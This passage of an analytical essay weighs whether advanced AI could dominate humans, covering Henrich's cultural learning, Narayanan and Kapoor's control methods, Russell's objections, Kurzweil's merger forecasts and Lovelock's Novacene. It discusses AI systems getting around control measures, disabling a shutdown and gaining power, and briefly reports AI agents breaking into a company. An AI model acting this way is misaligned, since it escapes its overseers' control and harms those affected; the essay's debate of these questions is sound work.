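Most species never enter this loop. A big brain uses a lot of energy, which is worthwhile only if there is already plenty to learn from others, and that in turn requires big brains. This would explain why chimpanzees did not enter it, even though they are clever and pass on some skills.

Henrich's best examples are of intelligent people without the right culture. In 1845, the British explorer John Franklin sailed for the Arctic with the best-equipped expedition of its time, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. Groups can also lose what they know without any change in their brains. When an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in the nineteenth century, the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks until Inuit who had travelled from Baffin Island taught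 them decades later.

Henrich also compares two imaginary populations. Each "genius" has a 10 percent chance of inventing some useful thing in a lifetime but has only one friend to learn from. Each "butterfly" has a 0.1 percent chance but has ten friends. In both groups, someone whose friend knows the invention learns it half the time. If *q* is the share of geniuses who end up with the invention, then

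*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *q*, which gives *q* = 18 percent.

The same calculation with ten friends gives 99.9 percent for the butterflies, although each is a hundred times less inventive. The example shows how a well-connected population can outdo a cleverer one, but Henrich chose the numbers to make his point, and an invention too hard for every butterfly would never appear among them.

Some researchers think culture explains less. The neuroscientist Jessica Cantlon and a colleague reviewed earlier experiments and found that people did better than animals on virtually every simple task, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*. They argue that small gains in processing power are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence. This is partly compatible with Henrich's account, since his loop also produces bigger brains. Intelligence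 was probably necessary for human dominance, but humans were highly intelligent for a very long time before they had anything like their present power. Russell's claim about gorillas is therefore incomplete. Humans dominate gorillas because humans could accumulate knowledge, which required large numbers of people, contact between groups and time as well as intelligence.

### Capability and power

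Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a technology that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society without being a rival species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call it a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They reject technological determinism and expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

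They think talk of "superintelligence" confuses capability (what a system can do) with power (roughly, the ability to change the world). Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes their claim that separating the two defeats the idea that "human labor will be superfluous". They think human power comes more from tools than from brainpower, so a capable AI system adds to the power of whoever uses it. This is an important difference from the gorillas' position, because gorillas could never use human inventions for their own ends.

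Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI systems with methods that engineers and institutions already use for other technology. Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its suppliers. Under the rule of "least privilege", the agent gets only the permissions it needs, so it can make payments up to a limit but cannot change the limit. A circuit breaker stops all payments if too many go out in an hour, and auditors check a sample afterwards. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, might cover the code that enforces the limit. None of these methods requires anyone to know the agent's goals, which is an advantage over plans that depend on giving a machine exactly the right ones.

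Russell would probably reply that a superhuman system will find ways around such limits. He compares "just switch it off" to advising someone to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. But both players in Go have the same moves available, while a company can withhold any power an agent doesn't need. Vinge's objections to confinement and built-in rules apply here too, because tight limits make an agent less useful. Competition then gives the company a reason to loosen them, so AI systems could gain power without seizing it.

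The two sides also have different systems in mind. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their division of labour between people and AI to superintelligent systems, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Russell's argument is about those systems. Ordinary institutions could therefore be good enough for the AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect but useless against the kind Russell fears.

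Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned with control over people. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, as governments worried about dangerous AI may want to do, because it would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents.

### What AI systems inherit

The evidence about culture is less reassuring than it might seem. A newly built machine has no ancestors to learn from, but developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. These systems therefore start with much of what humans have learned since the time of stone tools. One of the replies to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that someone with today's computing power and code in 1950 might not have got very far, because there was no internet to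 train on.

AI systems can also share what they learn in ways people can't. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train, and much of that expertise is lost when the expert dies. Someone can copy an AI system in minutes, and the copies can work together on a large scale, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In Henrich's terms, a population of such systems might be as inventive as the geniuses and have more contacts than the butterflies. So if collective learning made humans dominant, machines may be unusually well placed to become dominant too.

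This has limits. The Inuit knowledge that Franklin's men lacked was mostly in people's skills and habits, not in books. A thousand copies of one system probably also share the same blind spots, so they are less useful than a thousand people with different experiences. And when machines build on human culture, people can read and use much of what they add. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* predicts that groups of humans and AI systems will build culture together, which chimpanzees and humans have never done.

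One commenter on the forum post argues that no second gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans is possible. A species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and humans already do, so machines could only do it faster. But speed alone might be enough to leave humans behind. Another commenter imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives as usual. After a few such days, the sleeper would be hopelessly behind, despite being as intelligent as anyone else. As with Vinge's runaway progress, slow experiments and construction would limit how quickly a machine culture could pull ahead.

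### Coexistence between unequal species

Some critics of the gorilla comparison argue that even machines far more capable than people, with aims of their own, would be unlikely to conquer or exterminate anyone, because species of very different abilities mostly cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk close to their young. The wolves leave the young alone, probably because the monkeys help them find rodents, and the wolves may protect the monkeys from other predators. Humans need bees for pollination, keep away from jellyfish, and rarely think about plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for machines to exterminate people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. These critics therefore see no reason to expect catastrophe to be more common between machines and people than between species in nature.

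The Hawk-Dove game, a simple biological model by John Maynard Smith and George Price, shows why animals often hold back from fighting. Two animals want a resource worth *V*. "Hawks" fight for it, and the loser of a fight between hawks loses *C* through injury. "Doves" give way to hawks and share with other doves. If *C* is larger than *V*, the population settles at a share of *V*/*C* hawks. If the resource is worth 2 and the loss from injury is 10, 20 percent of the population are hawks, so most encounters are peaceful.

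However, the model assumes that both sides fight equally well. If one side nearly always wins and is rarely hurt, its best choice is to fight, and the weaker side's best choice is to give way. Very little violence follows, but the stronger side gets everything. For example, a stag that backs down from a bigger rival avoids injury but keeps no control over the outcome.

The weaker side does have one possible move, which is to commit itself irreversibly. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can beat a cleverer opponent. People might set up an automatic shutdown that nobody could cancel. This would work only if the machines believed the threat and could not disable the shutdown. The machines could also use the same tactic first.

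Habitat loss is a more serious problem for the ecological argument. The people who cleared forests for farms mostly had nothing against the animals living there, yet the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since 1850. The argument is about whether attacking another species is harder or riskier than avoiding it, but a species can lose its home without anyone deciding to attack it. A powerful group that wants the same land can do great harm through indifference, so the claim that greater ability leaves the odds unchanged is wrong.

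These losses don't show that extermination is the usual result. Most species that humans affect still exist, and machines might not compete for what people need. They could operate mainly in deserts or in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. But humans would be more like forest animals than plankton, because they would need land, metals and electricity that a machine economy might also use. Plankton live where people rarely want to build.

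Cooperation is safer than indifference only while the weaker side remains useful. Horses worked with humans for thousands of years, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and cars took over their work. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, has suggested that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, even though ants could do useful jobs in tiny spaces. AI systems can already talk to people, which improves the chances of a bargain. But European settlers could talk to the peoples whose land they took, and often signed treaties with them. Communication helps the weaker side mainly when that side has something the stronger side can't get more easily elsewhere, or when something forces the stronger side to keep its promises.

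The ecological argument is about survival, while Russell asked about supremacy and autonomy. If machines peacefully ignored people, humans might keep some autonomy wherever the machines had no plans, but they would have lost their supremacy. Mountain gorillas are in roughly this position. Their numbers have risen for decades, to more than a thousand, because people guard them, treat their injuries and protect their forests, but the gorillas have no way to make people continue.

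## Ray Kurzweil on extending human power by merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built the first reading machine for the blind and later worked at Google, thinks people can become part of the greater intelligence by merging with machines. They would then avoid the position of mountain gorillas, which depend on a more intelligent species they cannot join. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, promises that "we will gain power over our fates", including the power to live as long as we want. Vinge had also hoped for this kind of amplification but came to find it a little scary, while Kurzweil has defended it for more than twenty years.

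### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his forecasts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to every evolutionary process, biological or technological (Kurzweil, 2001). Each stage produces better methods that help create the next, so the process speeds up exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself increases.

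His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. The growth began long before microchips and continued as engineers moved from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

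The simplest version of his model has two equations. Computing power *V* is proportional to *W*, what people know about building computers, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power:

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*, so d*W*/d*t* = *abW*.

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. (The formula he prints for this has the square of time in the exponent, which is a slower curve than his own equations give.)

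The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of useful knowledge. If the yield instead falls as knowledge accumulates, so that d*W*/d*t* is proportional to the square root of *W*, knowledge grows only with the square of time and does not explode. The extra acceleration in the model comes entirely from spending, which cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. If spending on computing started at 1 percent of the economy and grew by 20 percent a year while the economy grew by 3 percent, it would take up the whole economy in about 30 years. Kurzweil expects the economy to speed up as well, but he bases that forecast on the same law.

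In the 2005 book, he fits the law into a six-epoch history of the universe. Each epoch stores information in a new way and uses it to create the next.

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. Biology: DNA records the results of evolution.
3. Brains: animals store and process information in neural patterns.
4. Technology: people build machines that do the same in hardware and software.
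5. Merger: human intelligence and technology combine, which begins the singularity.
6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads outwards from Earth and reorganises matter to compute.

In the last epoch, intelligence would control nature almost completely, taking over from what Kurzweil calls the "dumb" forces that move the planets. This epoch and the one before it are predictions, but listing them after four historical epochs makes them look like part of an established series.

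### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

Kurzweil also applies the law to progress in general. He claims that the rate of "paradigm shift", the appearance of fundamentally new technical methods, doubles every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, or a thousand times the progress made in the twentieth century.

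The total depends on which rate one uses for each decade. If every decade counts at its closing rate, the first runs at twice the rate of 2000 and the tenth at 1,024 times:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

If the rate rises continuously, the total is the area under the curve:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(*t*/10) d*t* = (10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

| Rate used for each decade | Twentieth century | Twenty-first century |
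|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | 10 years | 10,230 years |
| Continuous growth | 14 years | 14,800 years |
| Closing rate | 20 years | 20,460 years |

Kurzweil seems to have used closing rates, since they also give his figure of 20 years for the twentieth century. They also give the 25 years he claims the first century's worth of progress after 2000 will take (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100), whereas under continuous growth it would take 30. Using closing rates inflates his total by nearly 40 percent, but the ratio between the two centuries is about a thousand in every row.

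Elsewhere, Kurzweil gives an example that doesn't fit his law that the rate of progress doubles each decade. He writes that the first twenty years' worth of progress after 2000 will take fourteen years, and the next twenty only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that continuing this sequence soon leads to absurdity. If each interval were half the last, they would all fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubled each decade, the intervals would be about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they would shrink too slowly to add up to a finite date. Bess's objection therefore shows only that Kurzweil chose a bad example.

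A bigger problem is that adding up "years of progress" treats progress as a single quantity, so someone has to decide whether penicillin, the printing press and the World Wide Web are each one paradigm shift or several. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. If computer speed doubles every year, speed grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes this point about intelligence, which has no agreed measure. Many of the things people want from technology seem to improve more linearly. For example, life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country has risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, without accelerating.

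We can now also check Kurzweil's claim against recent history. If the rate of progress doubles each decade, the years from 2000 to 2026 contained about five times as much progress as the whole twentieth century, whichever row of the table one uses. The twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, synthetic fertiliser, nuclear weapons and computers to a world that mostly lacked electricity. Smartphones, gene editing and capable AI are large changes, but it is hard to believe that they amount to five times as much progress as that.

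### Objections to the curve

The usual objection is again that growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of each technology, but answers that a new method takes over when the old one levels off, as had happened four times in computing. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them. But chipmakers kept improving silicon, and AI developers got much of their extra computing power by buying many more chips and running them in parallel. Growth continued without the successor he named. This partly supports him, since he never claimed to know which design would replace flat chips, but four earlier switches are weak evidence that a replacement always arrives in time.

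Kurzweil also says that computers are far from their physical limits. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he says a two-pound computer could in principle be ten quadrillion times as powerful as all human brains together. But technologies don't always advance as far as physics allows. Airliners could fly faster, for example, but they fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

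A commenter quoted in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a forum discussion, suspected Kurzweil of picking technologies that fit his law and ignoring the rest. Another found the objection too vague to be useful, but drug research is a specific example. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years. Kurzweil answers that his law is most precise for information technology, and that everything of value will eventually become information technology. His plans for the human body depend heavily on that second claim, because they need drugs and implants that work.

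His evidence from deep history is weaker still. He plots major events, from the origin of life to the web, and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis supplied some of the data by merging several lists of events into 28 milestones, but later criticised Kurzweil's case for a lack of scientific rigour. But people divide recent history more finely than ancient history. A historian who chose a new milestone each time the distance to the present halved would get the straight line on Kurzweil's graph from any history. Kurzweil notes that fifteen lists show the same trend, but modern people made all fifteen and may share the same bias.

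This kind of chart also makes events seem to crowd together around the time its maker lives. Kevin Kelly wrote an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), Kurzweil replied that he means an event horizon, not a point where anything becomes infinite. That clarifies the term but doesn't resolve the problem with the date. Kurzweil often claims that progress has reached the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive, but an exponential curve has no knee. Where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

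Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves objected in 2011 that the more scientists learn about something as complicated as the brain, the harder the next advance becomes. Allen called this the "complexity brake". Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), adds that even exponentially improving AI might gain little if the problems it has to solve get harder faster than it improves. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his book.

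In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil answered this kind of objection by pointing to the human genome. It specifies the initial design of the brain in about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time, so he thought the design must be manageable. But length is a poor guide to difficulty. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people have spent thousands of years learning to play it well. The complexity brake ended up mattering less for AI than either side supposed, because developers did not have to understand the brain first.

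The philosopher David Thorstad questions the later stage, in which machines improve themselves. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". The history of chips gives some reason to agree. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so steady progress depended on a large increase in research effort. Kurzweil expects machines to supply the extra effort, and asks readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and faster than today's. This describes what might happen if machines reached that level, but doesn't show that they are likely to reach it.

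The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the disagreement more exact. It combines how much improvements in AI add to research with how much harder new ideas become to find in a single number, *r\**. In the long run, each additional percent of cumulative research changes the growth rate by *r\** − 1 percent. If *r\** is 1.2, the growth rate rises by 0.2 percent, and if it is 0.8, the rate falls by the same amount. Steady exponential growth requires *r\** to be exactly 1, which Kurzweil's basic equations assume without argument. Thorstad is right that such assumptions need evidence, but so do confident claims that *r\** is below 1.

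None of this counts much against the forecast for 2029, since an AI system could match people without ever having improved itself.

### From the 2001 essay to the 2024 sequel

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil gives no single date for the singularity, but he predicts that $1,000 will buy as much computing power as all human brains combined by about 2049. He also assures readers that the economic growth of the 1990s was not a bubble and that share prices ought to triple. American technology shares then lost more than half their value in under two years. By 2005, Kurzweil was writing about the "Internet bubble", in which share prices had risen far beyond what exponential growth could justify.

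The 2005 book adds the six epochs and sets the singularity at 2045. It predicts that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. It also repeats a 1999 forecast that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* calls it more a progress report than a sequel. Kurzweil now thinks his Turing forecast was too cautious, because an AI system has to play dumb to seem human. The new book spends more effort defending the economic effects of technology. Kurzweil also welcomes "cutting humans out of the loop of AI development" to speed up progress, which seems hard to reconcile with a promise of greater human power.

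His more specific forecasts have a mixed record.

| Forecast | Made in | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and contact lenses project full virtual reality onto the retina by 2010 | 2001 | Missed |
| Computers read documents and understand them by about 2020 | 2001 | Roughly right |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain by about 2023 | 2001 | Missed by a factor of ten or more, on his estimate of the brain |
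| Medicine can overcome most major diseases in the 2010s | 2005 | Missed |
| Scientists have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | 2005 | Missed |
| Tabletop machines make almost any product from cheap materials in the 2020s | 2005 | No sign of it |
| A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 1999 | Passed in short conversations |

On the last item, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time. In their 2025 results, the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. A two-hour interview by experts would be a much harder test.

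Kurzweil has also made a stronger prediction for 2029, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". If this means intellectual work, the prediction looks plausible as of late 2026, and far more so than most critics expected when he made it. AI systems write much of the software at some companies, solve mathematical problems that defeat most professionals and, according to developers, do a growing share of AI research. But people still have to direct and check long projects. If "everything" includes the work of a plumber or a nurse, three years looks too short.

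Kurzweil's predictions have been most accurate about software and least accurate about bodies and materials, but the merger depends on both. If machines match people roughly on time and brain implants arrive decades late, people will live for decades alongside more capable machines without having merged with them. They would then face Russell's gorilla problem, which the merger was supposed to avoid. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the sequel for Diplomatic Courier, complains that Kurzweil skips the steps between today's crude brain implants and microscopic robots.

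### Extending humanity or replacing it

Microscopic robots, which Kurzweil calls nanobots, are central to his plan. He expected them by about 2030. Billions of them, each no bigger than a blood cell, would settle in the brain's capillaries and communicate with neurons and with each other by radio. They could create new connections and link the brain to outside computers. He thinks the process would be easy to reverse because the nanobots could leave on command.

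Kurzweil (2011), in *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between ‘haves’ and ‘have nots’?*, told a school student that AI is meant to amplify human intelligence and that AI systems are "not a race apart". But he also expects the machine part of a merged mind to double in power every year while the biological part stays the same. If the two start out equal, the biological part is about 0.1 percent of the whole after ten years and about one millionth after twenty.

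Kurzweil says that the result of merging with machines would still be human, because future machines will derive from human civilisation. This test is too generous, because humans derive from ancestors they share with gorillas, yet nobody thinks those ancestors extended their power when humans took over the Earth. He also defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, but any sufficiently ambitious machine would fit that definition.

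A better argument for continuity is that the change would be gradual. Someone with a hearing implant is plainly the same person as before. If each addition leaves a person's memories, attachments and plans in place, there may be no step at which the human becomes a machine. No gorilla had this kind of personal continuity with a human.

Kurzweil himself explains why this might not be enough. Suppose a scanner copies his brain while he sleeps and starts a "new Ray" in a computer. If someone then told the original that he was no longer needed, he would not feel that he had survived. Replacing his neurons a few at a time also ends with a new Ray and no old one, even though nobody notices a death. But the atoms in everyone's body are replaced all the time too, and Kurzweil leaves the puzzle unsolved.

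Control is easier to judge than identity. A person who understands the implants and can remove them has gained a tool. But after twenty years of doubling, nearly all the thinking behind a decision to remove them would happen in the machine part. The person might still have the choice, but it would no longer give their biological part much of a check on the machine part.

Kurzweil's promise of power over our fates also conflicts with his 2001 essay, where he predicts that progress "will literally get out of our control" and dispel the illusion that people have their hand "on the plug". Both claims can be true only if "we" refers to unenhanced people when he predicts a loss of control and to the merged beings who come after them when he promises power.

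Kurzweil expects those who decline the merger to live well. Superhuman minds would appear to be their devoted servants, though serving them would take only a trivial part of those minds' ability. In an imaginary conversation in *The Six Epochs*, a woman called Molly concludes that she will be a "revered pet". Kurzweil's own character reassures her that machines will preserve biological people as humans preserve the rain forest, and she replies that this is just what she feared. He adds that the whole biosphere uses less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so keeping it would take few resources. This gives Molly a reason to hope for kindness but no way to insist on it. The merger would preserve the dominance of those who merge, provided they keep control of their own enhancements. Everyone else would be replaced, even if the outcome were still called human dominance.

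### Falling prices, ownership and government

It therefore matters who gets to merge. Kurzweil argues that access will spread beyond the rich because the price of information technology falls by about half each year. At that rate, a million-dollar implant would cost under $1,000 after ten years. He says that only the rich can afford new devices, which work badly at first, and that the devices are almost free by the time they work well. In 2005, he estimated that late adopters were about a decade behind early adopters, and he expected the gap to shrink to two or three years by 2025.

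Mobile phones, Kurzweil's favourite example, support him. There were about six billion of them when he made the same argument in *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Kurzweil, 2014). Joseph Ting, a medical researcher, replied that cheap phones were much worse than the best ones, and that a similar gap would persist in human enhancement because the best version would also keep improving.

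We can test this with Kurzweil's own numbers. If performance doubles every year, someone ten years behind has about a thousandth of the best available performance, while someone two and a half years behind has about a sixth. But Kurzweil expects the doubling to speed up too. If performance doubled every three months, a delay of two and a half years would again leave a roughly thousandfold gap. The gap narrows only if the delay shrinks faster than the doubling time. A large gap may not matter much for phones, but people with better minds could use their lead to shape the laws and markets everyone else depends on.

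Prices also don't fall by themselves. Kurzweil mentions AIDS drugs, which went from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to about a hundred in poor countries. The price fell largely because Indian companies made cheap copies and because governments and campaigners fought over patents. His example shows that politics can spread a technology, so it doesn't support a law of technology that makes politics unnecessary.

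Having access to a technology does not give people control over it, either. Billions of people can afford a smartphone, but a few companies decide what its software may do. This is an annoyance with a phone, but similar control over a brain implant could extend to its user's thoughts. Kurzweil raises this problem in his 2001 essay, where he asks "who is controlling the nanobots?" He warns that a government, an extremist group or a single clever person could put trillions of them into a water supply, to monitor or even control the people who drink it. He suggests regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and admits that balancing surveillance with privacy will be hard. He does not explain how people could stop a government that used nanobots against them.

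Reviewers of the 2024 book complain that it leaves out politics. The New Republic's reviewer sees an "anti-politics" in it and little suspicion of what states and companies might want. According to the review, Kurzweil regrets that Meta halted a project that could predict with 97 percent accuracy the words a user was thinking, and he praises gig work for its flexibility. In *The many and the singularity*, Hawkins objects to a "blithe dismissal of people as a passive mass".

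The complaint is overstated if taken literally. Kurzweil has proposed rules against nanobots that can reproduce in the wild, and told Congress that the country needed a rapid defence against engineered viruses. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* lists the rich-poor divide and government regulation among the criticisms his 2005 book answers. But he mostly treats politics as a source of accidents and delays. He calls objections such as those to stem-cell research "stones in the water", which the stream of progress flows around, and says that the wars and depressions of the twentieth century had no effect on his curve. This is close to technological determinism, although he names economic competition as the driving force. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who shares many of his expectations, wants people to give up some technologies altogether. Kurzweil replies that broad bans would be economic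 suicide and would drive the work underground.

Huminski's objection is harder to answer because it assumes Kurzweil's forecast is right. Kurzweil reassures workers that people have always found new jobs, as bank tellers did after cash machines. But Huminski argues that if change accelerates as Kurzweil predicts, society will have no time to adjust. By 2045, the rate of change would be about 23 times that of 2000. Changes that once took thirty years would take about sixteen months, while elections and lawsuits would still take as long as they do now.

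In his questions and answers from 2005, Kurzweil also says that only a still more intelligent AI system could protect people from a dangerous one. Asked what happens if that system is also unfriendly, he says history shows that the more intelligent civilisation prevails, and refers readers to a later chapter for his full strategy. That claim is very close to the assumption behind Russell's gorilla comparison, and it gives people who stay as they are no protection of their own.

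## James Lovelock's Novacene and a lesser place for humans on Earth

In Kurzweil's future, people who decline to merge with machines live as well-kept pets. James Lovelock, the British chemist who proposed that life regulates the Earth's climate, expected roughly the same for everyone and told readers not to fear it. His 2019 book *Novacene* probably makes the clearest case for welcoming human demotion. It also argues that machines would have a selfish reason to keep people alive, because living things cool the planet.

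### Butler's horses and dogs

The idea is much older than computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler, who signed the letter "Cellarius", described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and evolving much faster than animals because people kept improving the useful ones. Engineers were also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. Eventually, he wrote, people would be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

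Butler argued that the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He was at least partly joking, since he also claimed that eating meat had made farm animals happier. But he said machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and people were already using machines to make machines. He ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a fictional treatise against machines complains that many people seem willing to accept "so dishonourable a future".

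American farmers kept few horses once they had tractors, so the precedent is not reassuring for humans. For his argument, Lovelock needed a kind of dependence that would last even as manufacturing improved, and he looked for it in the climate.

### How Daisyworld regulates its temperature

Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis in the 1970s, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. Lovelock's main evidence was that the Earth has stayed habitable for 3.5 billion years even though the Sun has become about 20 percent brighter. Critics objected that the hypothesis seemed to require organisms to plan for the good of the planet. Lovelock designed an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, to show that regulation can emerge "without any need for foresight or planning" (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008, *Daisyworld*).

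Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, give the equations. The model works as follows.

1. The planet has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect. Bare ground reflects 50 percent of sunlight, black daisies 25 percent and white daisies 75 percent.
2. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C. At temperature *T*, the growth rate is β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)².
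3. If a kind covers a share *a* of the planet and *x* is the share still bare, its cover changes at the rate *a*(*x*β − 0.3), where 0.3 is the death rate.
4. Black daisies absorb more light, so they are always warmer than white ones.
5. Under a weak sun, black daisies grow faster because they are warmer, and their spread heats the planet. As the sun brightens, white daisies gain the advantage, and their spread cools it.

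When both kinds persist, growth must balance death for each. They therefore have the same growth rate, and their temperatures must lie equally far above and below 22.5 °C. With Watson and Lovelock's values, black daisies settle at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C, whatever the sun does. Solving the equations for three levels of sunlight gives these results:

| Brightness of the sun | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies | Temperature of bare planet |
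|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 67% | 0% | 26 °C | 5 °C |
| 0.94 | 34% | 34% | 22.5 °C | 22.5 °C |
| 1.36 | 0% | 67% | 19 °C | 51 °C |

The planet gets cooler as the sun brightens by more than 80 percent, although the daisies have no goal. Beyond a brightness of about 1.56, the white daisies die out and the temperature jumps from about 31 °C to 62 °C. The sun would then have to dim to about 1.22 before they could return. Lovelock feared that the real Earth could similarly regulate itself well for a long time and then fail abruptly.

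Watson and Lovelock warned that they were not modelling the Earth. To test whether the result depended on the daisies having convenient colours, they added white clouds that formed over the black daisies, so that both kinds cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still stabilised the temperature. Watson and Lovelock concluded that regulation came from the peaked growth curve, which all living things share.

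That is a good answer to the charge of mysticism but not much evidence about the Earth. The geophysicist James Kirchner, in an abstract reproduced in SciSpace's *Daisyworld*, argues that life destabilises the climate in many ways. Warmer soils, for example, can release more carbon dioxide, which causes further warming. Watson himself later moved away from the claim that any living planet will regulate its climate. He suggested that complex life could only have evolved where the climate happened to stay stable, so anyone able to ask the question will find that their planet had a stable past. If he is right, the Earth's past stability does not guarantee that life will go on regulating the climate, and machines would have less reason to rely on it.

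### Machines with an interest in a cool planet

Lovelock called his future beings cyborgs, although he meant fully engineered beings with no flesh. He thought they would evolve from AI systems such as AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go, and would begin a new age, the Novacene. In a passage reposted in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100*, he wrote that they could in theory be a million times faster than people, but that about 10,000 times was realistic. He estimated that people are about that much faster than plants. At that ratio, a cyborg would wait the equivalent of a week for a person to finish a one-minute sentence.

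Lovelock expected the cyborgs to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people, though Vinge had used the example of a sped-up dog to argue that speed alone doesn't make a mind better. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, he imagines the cyborgs exhibiting live humans, much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants to Londoners. People would have no more authority over the cyborgs than a pet has over its owner.

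He did not fear this, partly because of what he valued and partly because of the machines' interests. He thought humans mattered mainly because through them the universe had begun to understand itself. Since the cyborgs would understand it better, people could be proud of having produced them, as parents are. This argument persuades only people who already think understanding matters most. A person might reasonably care more about friendship, or about particular people and places, none of which the cyborgs would inherit. And nobody can say whether the cyborgs would experience anything. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon made a related objection to Lovelock's forecasts, that nobody yet knows how brains work or what consciousness is.

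Lovelock's argument from interests is easier to test. The science writer Corey Powell reports in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that, in Lovelock's view, neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate more than about 50 °C. Organic life helps keep the Earth below that temperature, so the cyborgs would protect organic life, including humans. Lovelock said that "Gaia will keep the peace" between humans and cyborgs.

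### Would machines need living things for cooling?

A better reason for the 50 °C limit than the heat tolerance of circuits is the danger of a runaway greenhouse effect, in which heat evaporates seawater, the vapour traps more heat, and the planet ends up like Venus. No electronics in use today would last long at Venus's 460 °C. The limit can't come from the circuits, because processors in today's data centres often run hotter than 50 °C.

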